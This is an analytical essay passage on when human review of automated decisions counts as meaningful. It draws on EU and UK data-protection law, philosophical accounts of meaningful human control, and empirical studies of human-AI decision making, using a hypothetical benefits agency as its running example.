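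Suppose first that software approves or refuses 8,000 easy claims with no review, while officers decide the other 2,000. The 8,000 decisions are solely automated if they come from the scoring system. The law applies to each claimant's decision separately, so the officers' careful work on the other claims doesn't change this. Approvals count as well as refusals, because an approval also has a legal effect and the software may have set the payment too low.

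In the EU, the agency would need a law that authorises these decisions and provides safeguards. In Britain, it could go ahead without a special law for automated decisions if it had an ordinary legal basis and offered the Article 22C safeguards. But decisions on claims that depend on a disability would need explicit consent, or legal authorisation together with a recognised public interest, because health data are sensitive.

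The random check described earlier, in which officers decide 5% of the easy claims, would give 400 people a human decision and leave 7,600 with automated ones. The agency could also let the software approve claims by itself but send every proposed refusal to an officer. The approvals would remain solely automated, so an EU agency would still need a law authorising them, but people like the cleaner would get a human decision before losing any money.

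Now suppose that an officer handles every claim and has full authority on paper, but sees only the score and two buttons, "Approve" and "Refuse". Someone who sees only "78" can't consider the relevant data, so the review doesn't meet the EU guidance, the ICO's criteria or California's definition (though California's rules apply to businesses and wouldn't cover a public agency). All 10,000 decisions would therefore be solely automated. More training or a longer time limit wouldn't fix this, because the payslips would still be missing.

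The officer who actually handled the cleaner's claim is a harder case, because the screen gave a reason as well as a recommendation and the officer could have asked for payslips. But according to the log, the officer refused the claim after 35 seconds without opening or requesting a document. That refusal would probably count as solely automated. If the same officer asks the next claimant for payslips and weighs them against the score, that decision is a human one. The agency can't settle the matter by pointing to the officer's powers in the procedure manual, because the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

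In the third arrangement, software decides all the claims and a person looks at one only if the claimant appeals. Every initial decision is solely automated in both the EU and Britain. The ICO's draft states that the person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Human intervention on request is one of the safeguards an organisation owes people because a decision was solely automated, so offering it can't show that the decision wasn't.

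In California, a private lender that lets customers appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision may not have to let them opt out of automated decisions. The lender must still give notice and explain the decision on request.

An appeal can also be a formality. Under the 2018 guidance, the person who reviews a contested decision should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the claimant provides. The cleaner's appeals officer did this by reading her payslips. If that officer had seen only the score of 78 and confirmed the refusal, the agency would have taken a solely automated decision and also failed to provide the safeguard.

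## What makes a human role meaningful

The legal tests require a reviewer with authority, competence and information, but leave open why these matter and whether they are enough. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to answer both questions, partly by developing the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons.

In March 2013, a British defence minister promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this rules out very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. The group called instead for *meaningful human control* over individual attacks. The operator would need adequate information about the target and the attack's likely effects, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the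 information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the result.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people soon began using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear what the person was supposed to control. The same ambiguity exists at the benefits agency, where managers control the threshold but not the decision on the cleaner's claim.

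### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They start from the main purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, they can carry out that action, they know enough to choose it, and they want to. This gives four conditions:

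- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risks and what each intervention would do.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

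An officer at the benefits agency would lack causal power if they clicked "Approve" and the software restored the refusal overnight. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option" and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. Asking the cleaner for payslips was a real option, but an unattractive one because it would have put the officer further behind.

The officer had poor epistemic access because the screen showed no monthly breakdown. It would have been enough to see one odd month and know that payslips could explain it, even without understanding how the software arrived at 78.

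Self-control fails when an officer is too exhausted to concentrate, or when the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. These failures are therefore often the fault of the job rather than the officer.

Intentions can fail through prejudice, as when an officer deliberately refuses people with foreign names, or through conflicting duties. An officer who must both correct unfair refusals and meet a savings target has a reason to leave some unfair refusals uncorrected. Faas and colleagues accept that designers can't prevent bad intentions, but suggest that more satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

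Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it isn't a separate condition.

The conditions may also affect one another. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how people perceive their role, not about how much they know, but it suggests that an officer with only pseudo-options may soon stop feeling responsible for the claims.

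A weakness of the four conditions is that they don't define "enough". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, since overseeing a factory robot takes different knowledge and powers from overseeing a university admissions tool. But an agency can't tell from the definition whether its officers know enough about late wages, so it has to find out whether they catch the errors.

### Tracking and tracing

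In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) judge the whole arrangement of people, software and rules instead of the individual reviewer. They adapt the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Their version has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

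*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, its behavior would have changed in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

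Suppose the cleaner has a neighbour who really does earn €2,000 every month. The agency has a good reason to refuse the neighbour, and this reason doesn't apply to the cleaner. But it would refuse both, so its decisions don't track that reason. Its decision about the neighbour is right only by coincidence, just as a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them is right about a wolf photographed in snow.

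*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the agency, nobody would meet the condition if the provider's engineers knew that the software reads a single month but assumed that officers would catch late wages, while the officers accepted responsibility for their refusals but believed that the software had checked the whole year.

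Managers can't close this gap just by naming someone responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act on that responsibility.

Neither condition requires a reviewer for each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come from designers or legislators, or from changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes for self-driving cars. If the agency switched to a three-month average, its refusals would take late wages into account without an officer reviewing any case.

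Control in this sense can also serve bad ends. A director who knowingly set up the system to refuse eligible people, and accepted responsibility for doing so, could have full control of the agency's wrongdoing. Sterz and colleagues would call an officer with the same aim ineffective, because the officer's intentions don't fit the role.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons count, and which ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on later work that separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an officer who applies the income limit perfectly to March's figure might defeat the benefit's purpose, which is to help people on low pay with their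 rent. Kozlovski adds that the reasons may not favour a single answer, so two conscientious officers could decide the same borderline claim differently without either making a mistake.

### A definition based on results

In summer 2025, researchers from several disciplines met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to agree on a definition of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present the result in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

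The paper builds on the conditions in Sterz and colleagues' paper, and the two share some authors. To monitor, the person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible. These are only preconditions, and the final test is how the person's role affects the harm.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to pass that test. In a *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they find and correct its mistakes. In *synergy*, they also leave its correct outputs unchanged often enough that people and software together do better than either would alone. The agency's officers detect some errors but are far from synergy, because they change almost as many recommendations from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

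The definition also covers people who study results over weeks or months and then have the system changed. The director who orders a three-month average after reading the appeal figures is exercising oversight, though the ICO wouldn't count this as involvement in any individual decision.

### Five difficult reviewers

Often the three accounts reach the same verdict, but they come apart in unusual cases. Here they are applied to five imaginary officers.

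| Officer | What the case isolates | Four conditions | Tracking and tracing | Harm reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully and rightly agrees every time | The ability to correct errors, without any corrections | All met | Tracking holds | None so far |
| Overrides at random | Fitting intentions | Fails | Tracking fails; tracing may hold | Negative |
| Has full authority but sees only the system's own summary | Epistemic access | Fails for anything the summary hides | Depends on the summary and on who understands it | Probably little |
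| Must justify overrides but never approvals | Incentives, and through them intentions | Weakened | Responds only to strong reasons | Could go either way |
| Has twenty seconds per case | Time, and through it epistemic access | Fails for anything slow to check | Responds only to what is obvious | Some, if some errors are obvious |

The careful officer opens every file, compares the payslips and finds that the software was right each time. This officer would have changed a wrong recommendation, so the decisions track the relevant reasons, and Sterz and colleagues would call the review effective. Under the Dagstuhl definition, the review has prevented nothing yet. The officer still lowers the expected harm if the software might go wrong later, but adds nothing to accuracy if it never does.

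The random officer reverses one recommendation in ten without considering the claim. If 100 of 2,500 recommendations are wrong, this officer corrects about 10 errors and creates about 240, raising the total to about 330. The officer may have the power, knowledge and self-control to do better, but isn't trying to reduce risk. Tracking fails because the result doesn't depend on anything about the claimant. Tracing may still hold because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome.

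The third officer can change any decision but reads only a paragraph written by the software, such as "Income above limit; no special circumstances found". A reliable summary may be enough for routine facts. But the officer is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, and a summary based on the wrong month's income will repeat the mistake instead of revealing it. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a similar problem in 1979. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 article by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, recounts that the operators exposed the reactor core partly because their instruments showed an open valve as closed.

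This case also shows a disagreement about whose understanding counts. If a designer knows exactly what the summary leaves out and accepts responsibility for it, the tracing condition can be met even though the officer understands very little. Sterz and colleagues would still call the officer ineffective.

The fourth officer must write a report for each override but can approve a recommendation with one click. The officer can still override, and so keeps causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn that officers who expect to have no good explanation may not override at all, which makes their intentions less fitting. If a report takes twenty minutes and officers normally spend three on a claim, an officer with a mild suspicion of late wages will probably not pursue it. The claim is then refused partly because of paperwork that has nothing to do with the cleaner. But if most of the overrides it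 deters would have been wrong, the rule could reduce harm, which would count in its favour under the Dagstuhl definition. Requiring reasons for a sample of approvals as well would make the rule less one-sided.

The fifth officer also has causal power, because twenty seconds is long enough to click either button. It may be long enough to notice a claimant whose recorded age is 140, but not to compare three months of payslips. Review at this speed could therefore work well for typing errors and fail completely for late wages. If a manager chose the time limit knowing this, the missed errors are traceable to the manager.

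### Does a low override rate prove rubber-stamping?

Critics of human review often point out that reviewers change almost nothing. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The software gets some cases wrong.
2. A reviewer who assessed every case would notice the wrong outputs.
3. A reviewer who noticed a wrong output would change it.
4. This reviewer changes hardly any outputs.
5. So this reviewer isn't assessing the cases.

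The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because "some" and "hardly any" could be the same number. If the software is wrong in two cases out of a thousand, a perfect reviewer will change only those two. The careful officer is the extreme example of this.

The critic can fix this by measuring the software's errors and showing that the reviewer changes far fewer outputs than are wrong. The argument then depends on the other two premises, and both can be false. The second is false when the evidence isn't in the file. An officer without a monthly breakdown could study every claim and still miss late wages. The third is false when an officer notices a mistake but can't face the report. The override rate also doesn't measure influence on the software's inputs, which the Polish clerks had.

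An override rate far below the error rate still shows that review leaves most errors uncorrected. Every correction is an override, so the number of overrides limits the number of corrections. If 400 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and officers change only 50, they have corrected at most 12.5% of the errors. An agency should worry about that even if its officers read every word. Nobody published the error rate needed to do this calculation for the Polish clerks.

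The opposite argument, that frequent overrides prove real review, is worse. The random officer overrides 10% of outputs, five times the agency's average. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel "needed". To distinguish the careful officer from one who clicks "confirm" all day, the agency would have to see how each handles an output that the agency knows is wrong.

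### What the person is there to do

Whether a role is meaningful also depends on its purpose. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argues that people call for human control without saying what it is for, even though the purpose determines where people are needed. A benefits agency might want human control for four purposes.

One reason to keep a person in the loop is accuracy. When the aim is safety and precision, Davidovic treats where to place the person as a purely empirical question. If the person makes the decisions worse, accuracy is no reason to keep them in the loop.

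The agency might also want discretion in unusual cases. Suppose a claimant goes €10 over the limit because she worked an extra shift to pay for a funeral. The software is right under the rule, but an officer with discretion could still pay her. An auditor who checked decisions only against the rule would count this as a wrongful override. An agency that wants discretion therefore has to say when officers may depart from the rule, or its statistics will count against officers who do.

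For accountability, the person's position matters less than a clear assignment of responsibility. Davidovic would allow even an arbitrary assignment, which conflicts with Kozlovski's view that the person must be equipped for the responsibility. The conflict shrinks once accountability is divided into parts. Kozlovski separates *answerability*, which is being in a position to explain a decision, from being a fair target for blame. With a clear assignment, the cleaner knows whom to complain to, but that person may still be unable to explain the decision. Software can sometimes show why a decision was made, as Davidovic notes, but it can't take responsibility for the decision.

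The last purpose is respect for the person affected. Some people think it is wrong to leave decisions about lethal force, medical care or social services entirely to a machine, even if it makes no mistakes. On this view, the careful officer who always agrees is still useful, because someone has considered each claimant as an individual. The officer with twenty seconds hardly considers claimants as individuals, however accurate the results.

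These purposes can require an agency to use its officers differently. To improve accuracy, it might move them from individual claims to checking the income rule. To show respect, it might keep them on refusals and have them speak to claimants first. Davidovic also lists institutional stability, but does not decide whether it is a good reason to want human control. The appearance of control may be enough for stability, so an agency with only that aim could leave its officers powerless as long as nobody found out.

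### The person on the other side

Nearly all of these conditions concern people who work for the agency or its provider. An ideal officer could meet all of them without the cleaner ever learning that the agency had counted €2,000 for March. Ji (2026) makes this objection to the literature on human oversight in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji argues that this literature usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, such as a judge, doctor or caseworker, and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and influence it.

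One reply is that a right to contest the decision fills this gap. Davidovic already counts affected people's ability to challenge an output as a form of human control. This reply is strong in the cleaner's case, because she knew why March looked odd and the officer who refused her claim didn't.

It works only if the claimant can use the right. She has much less to challenge if the letter gives the reason as "income above limit" than if it reads "we counted €2,000 for March". Her appeal also took eleven weeks, while her rent was presumably due every month. Had the agency sent her the figure and waited a few days before refusing, she could have corrected it before losing anything. The officer would also have had better information, so giving claimants a say can improve the officer's epistemic access.

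Ji's further point, that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target, such as eligibility or credit, is harder to answer. The cleaner can argue that her income was below the limit, but she can't use her appeal to ask why one month's income should decide the matter, or who chose that rule. Many successful appeals might persuade the director to change the rule, but the decision would still be the director's.

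Ji is mainly concerned with decisions that shape the course of a life, where people may still be working out what they want. The point is less pressing for the cleaner, who already knows she wants help with her rent. It applies better to the Polish job centres. A right to contest the profile might have moved someone to a better category, but unemployed people would have had a say in what the categories were only if they had helped design the system.

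## Whether adding a reviewer improves decisions

Adding a reviewer can increase the number of wrong decisions, even if the reviewer has authority, information and good intentions. Reviewers can overrule correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and there are usually far more correct ones.

### Corrections and new mistakes

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a benefit, three rates determine the effect of review on accuracy. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. Reviewers remove *e* × *d* of the errors and add (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones, so the error rate after review is

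*e* − *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Review therefore reduces errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The benefits agency's software gets 400 of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, so *e* is 4%. If the officers check every claim in the same 133 hours they spent on the 2,000 hard ones under selective routing, they have 48 seconds per claim. Suppose the screen now shows income month by month, so that even at this speed they correct 30% of the wrong recommendations. They then fix 120 errors and miss 280. If they wrongly override 1% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, they add 96 errors, for a total of 376. If they wrongly override 2%, they add 192, for a total of 472, which is more than the 400 without review. At a rate of 1.25%, they add as many errors as they fix.

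The agency can't tell which of these two groups of officers it has by counting overrides, but it can find out fairly easily by having specialists re-check a sample of them. The agency doesn't first need to work out how often the software is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first group, 120 of 216 are right (56%), and in the second, 120 of 312 are (38%). This test doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers, such as different payment amounts, because an officer can then replace one wrong answer with another.

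### Better software is harder to improve on

The same condition can be written as *d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*. The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one, so officers must be more than that many times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

| Software's error rate | Correct outputs for each wrong one | Break-even wrongful override rate, if officers catch 30% of errors |
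|---|---|---|
| 16% (the agency's hard claims) | about 5 | 5.7% |
| 4% (all its claims) | 24 | 1.25% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.03% |

Suppose the provider improves the software so that it gets only 1% of claims wrong. The first group of officers, who used to cut errors from 400 to 376, now fix 30 errors and introduce 99. Total errors rise from 100 to 169, even though the officers are as careful as before, because they review far more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

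The table is not a forecast, because the officers' rates may change along with the software's. The errors that remain after the software improves may be the hardest to see, which would lower the catch rate. Officers who come to trust the software may override it less often, which would lower both rates.

Average accuracy also doesn't account for sudden software failures. Suppose the improved system normally errs on 1% of claims, but a broken link to the tax office raises this to 20% for a month. If the officers correct and introduce errors at the same rates as before, they correct 600 errors that month and add 80, leaving 520 fewer errors overall. In an ordinary month, they add 69 errors overall. Review would then break even on errors if about one month in eight were that bad. But an agency that expects such failures could probably detect them more cheaply with a random check like the one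 described earlier, and bring in the officers only when the error rate jumps.

### When one kind of error is worse

So far, every error has counted the same, but wrongly refusing someone's rent money may do much more damage than paying someone who earns slightly too much. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €2,000 and a wrong payment €500, counting the harm to the claimant as well as the agency's money. The second group of officers, who catch 30% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations, would then have very different effects when reviewing recommendations to refuse than when reviewing recommendations to pay.

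| | 1,500 "Refuse" recommendations | 8,500 "Approve" recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review (4%) | 60 wrong refusals | 340 wrong payments |
| Errors the officers correct | 18, saving €36,000 | 102, saving €51,000 |
| Errors the officers create | 29 wrong payments, costing €14,500 | 163 wrong refusals, costing €326,000 |
| Net effect | Gain of €21,500 | Loss of €275,000 |

The officers create more errors than they correct on both refusals and approvals. The errors they create are less serious than the ones they correct on refusals, but more serious on approvals. The agency should therefore have them check only the refusals, which takes 20 hours at 48 seconds each. A fraud investigator who cares more about wrong payments would weigh the errors differently and might reach the opposite answer, so someone has to decide openly how bad each kind of error is.

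### What the experiments found on average

The agency's figures are invented, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 real experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination on the same task. The paper puts the 370 results from these experiments on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

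Combinations of people and automated systems beat people working alone by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first comparison is relevant to a court that must have a judge and is deciding whether to buy software. An agency that already has software and is deciding whether to add officers needs to compare the combination with the software alone.

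The most useful result for that decision is that the effect of combining people and AI depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the agency's officers do.

One research team tested both situations with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the net-gain condition, since someone who knows birds well can reject the AI's bad answers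 without rejecting many good ones.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as benefits officers do, human-AI combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When people created text or images, for example, combinations scored 0.19 higher, though this gain was not statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

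The results behind these averages varied widely. In the comparison with the better party, almost 98% of the variation came from differences between studies, not from sampling error. That comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because chance probably inflated the higher of the two parties' measured averages. Most experiments scored overall accuracy, so a reviewer who prevented one disaster but caused two trivial mistakes would count as harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people in the process may still make sense if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

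The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison, and leaving out the unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Newer AI systems have therefore not removed the shortfall, although few of the papers measured it.

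Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is exploratory, and that these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result supports the idea that an agency would gain more from asking officers to obtain missing payslips than from asking them to repeat the software's judgement.

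### Clinicians with a language model

Medicine has some of the most careful trials, but still not many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide for the estimate to be useful. On combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, also pooled from two studies, clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher, but Wang and colleagues would expect the effect in a new setting to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41.

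These figures compare assisted clinicians with unassisted ones. In the few studies that also tested the model alone, the combination did not always do better. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of an assistant designed to compare clinicians' diagnostic opinions with its own and comment on the differences. The 70 clinicians were right 75% of the time with their usual resources, and 82% or 85% with the assistant, depending on who gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the combination was not statistically significant, but nothing in the results suggests that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an earlier trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did well alone.

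Data from ordinary clinics come closer to measuring how often reviewers catch errors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya in which assessors found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. The advice ended up in the final notes in 67 of those cases, and clinicians kept it out in the other 48, or 42%. That is a better catch rate than the agency's officers achieve. But these figures don't include how often the clinicians discarded good advice, so we can't tell whether they improved on the model.

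### Risk scores in the hands of lay people

Two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen are among the clearest demonstrations of people making software's predictions worse. American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a similar score and tested it on 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of being arrested again or missing a court date. About half also saw the score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what each had done, and they paid participants more for accurate estimates.

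| | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (harmless defendants rated high-risk) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |

People's estimates were more accurate when they saw the score, but adding their judgment did not improve on the score alone. Only 24% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it was, and the few who copied it did best. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own estimates, the less accurate those estimates tended to be.

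The participants also added a racial bias. When the score was higher than unaided participants' estimates, it raised the estimates of participants who saw it 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were 36% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants. This second difference seems to have arisen partly because participants raised their estimates for defendants with many previous arrests, which the score had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants.

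Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, looked for a better way to present the score. They recruited 1,156 people for the bail task and 732 for a similar task about loans, and split them into six groups. One group saw no score, one saw only the score, and the other four saw the score with an addition, such as an explanation or feedback on each answer. Most versions made people more accurate than those who saw no score. But in the bail task, participants averaged 0.768 across all groups, against 0.803 for the score alone, and no version led them to rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

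These results are strong evidence against one kind of review, in which an untrained person sees the facts the software used and little else. The profiles added only race and gender to the five facts behind the score. The participants had no experience of the job and could not phone a defendant's employer or ask a lawyer what had happened at the last hearing. A judge or benefits officer often has experience and can make such inquiries. Green and Chen acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether those advantages are enough for review to improve decisions.

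### Child protection workers

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from professionals who had information the software lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. If the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home is high enough, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

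For a time, a database fault put wrong information into the score calculation, often zeros for families that had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those where the recalculated score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. When the recalculated score was high enough to trigger the mandatory label, workers investigated about as often whether the screen showed a much lower score or the correct one.

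Workers also noticed some errors in the other direction. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given that label because of a miscalculation.

The workers rejected 43% of the faulty labels and 34% of all labels, a real but modest gap of nine points. Suppose every correctly calculated label had deserved an investigation. Then more than half of the workers' rejections would have been right only if at least about 40% of the labels were faulty, which is unlikely because most displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones. But the recalculated score can't settle which families should have been investigated, because it measures one kind of risk and workers were supposed to consider other things, such as whether someone had recently investigated the family. The study therefore shows that workers could tell faulty scores from sound ones to some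 degree, but not that they made fewer mistakes than the score would have made alone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think three circumstances helped. The workers heard the call itself. They could open the county's records, which still had the correct family history when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Their successors may therefore do worse, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

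*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county that followed 4,681 children and measured harm to them directly. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could look up a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care. They chose to do so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than among the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't just follow the score. Their notes suggest that it freed them from searching through family history and let them focus on what had changed. The gains came mostly in the more complicated cases.

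This trial is sometimes an awkward fit for arguments about human review because the researchers varied whether teams had the score, not whether people were involved. It shows that the score helped the teams. Letting the software decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated from the data how it would have done. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and that the teams protected Hispanic and low-income children from the excessive investigation it would have produced. The score, in turn, seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black children, though they made up only about 4% of the sample.

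The two sets of studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Green and Chen's participants had almost nothing to add to the score, while the child protection workers had the caller's account and years of practice. The cleaner's officer has the authority to obtain new information but not the time, so the officer's review might or might not improve the decision.

### The objection from policing

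All the tools in the last two groups of studies produced a number. A police force that asks a language model to summarise witness statements instead gets several pages of fluent prose. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review can't work in the same way for this kind of output. They distinguish *narrow* AI, which is built and tested for one task, from *general-purpose* AI, which is built on language models and attempts almost anything a user asks for.

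With a narrow tool, the officer and the software do different jobs. The tool estimates the risk that someone will reoffend, with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether that estimate makes sense given what else they know about the person. But a general-purpose system that analyses a case file does the officer's own job. Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in the analysis, the reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the software is unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the software was supposed to save. A force therefore can't have both the full time savings and the full safety of human judgement, which is why they call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks.

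Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A clerk may need an hour to find the one payslip that explains an odd month in a thick file, but once the software points to the page, anyone can confirm it in seconds. A reviewer can also sometimes recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. If a summary places a witness in Leeds but her statement places her in York, the reviewer can tell that the summary is wrong without knowing who committed the crime.

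The argument also treats being able to do a task as if it made help with the task worthless. Let *T* be the time to do the work by hand, *V* the time to check a draft, and *p* the share of drafts that fail the check, so that someone has to start again. Using the software saves time if

*V* + *p* × *T* < *T*.

Suppose a case summary takes an hour to write by hand, and one AI draft in five fails review and has to be rewritten from scratch. If checking a draft takes 20 minutes, the average summary takes 32 minutes and the force saves nearly half its time. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes and the force would be better off without the software. The argument from policing is right only in the second case, so whether it applies depends on how long a proper check takes.

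| What the software produces | What a proper check involves | Is checking much cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| The page in a long file that explains an odd month's income | Reading that page | Yes |
| The rule that covers an unusual claim, with a quotation | Reading the rule and comparing it with the claim | Usually, unless a better rule exists |
| A summary of a 200-page case file | Checking each statement, then reading the file for anything left out | For false statements, yes; for omissions, hardly |
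| An opinion on whether a witness is credible | Forming an opinion from the same evidence | No |

Checking takes little effort when the answer points to evidence that settles the matter. It takes a lot of effort when something might be missing, because a reviewer can't discover a missing fact by reading only what is there. It takes the most effort when the output is a judgement with no agreed standard, which is the kind of work Relins and Birks mostly discuss. Checks can miss problems even in work that looks easy to check. Relins and Birks cite a study in which AI-written code often passed its automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

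The limited evidence on time suggests that the savings are smaller than buyers might hope. In a randomised trial of hospital paperwork, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, some clinicians edited AI drafts and others wrote the documents themselves. The main analysis found no significant difference in time, though a second found that editing was faster for discharge summaries and slower for discharge referrals. In the three studies that Wang and colleagues could pool, clinicians with a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

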